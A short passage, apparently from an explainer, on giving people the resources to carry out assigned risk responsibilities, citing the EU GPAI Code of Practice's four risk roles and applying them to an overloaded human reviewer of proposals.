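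Employers can reduce the problem by giving people the means to carry out the responsibilities they are assigned. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that develop general-purpose AI models must assign four responsibilities for managing the most serious risks (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance). They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. For a reviewer with 300 proposals a day, the equivalent would be a written limit on the number of proposals, access to the evidence behind each one, and the right to leave a proposal unapproved when there isn't time to check it.
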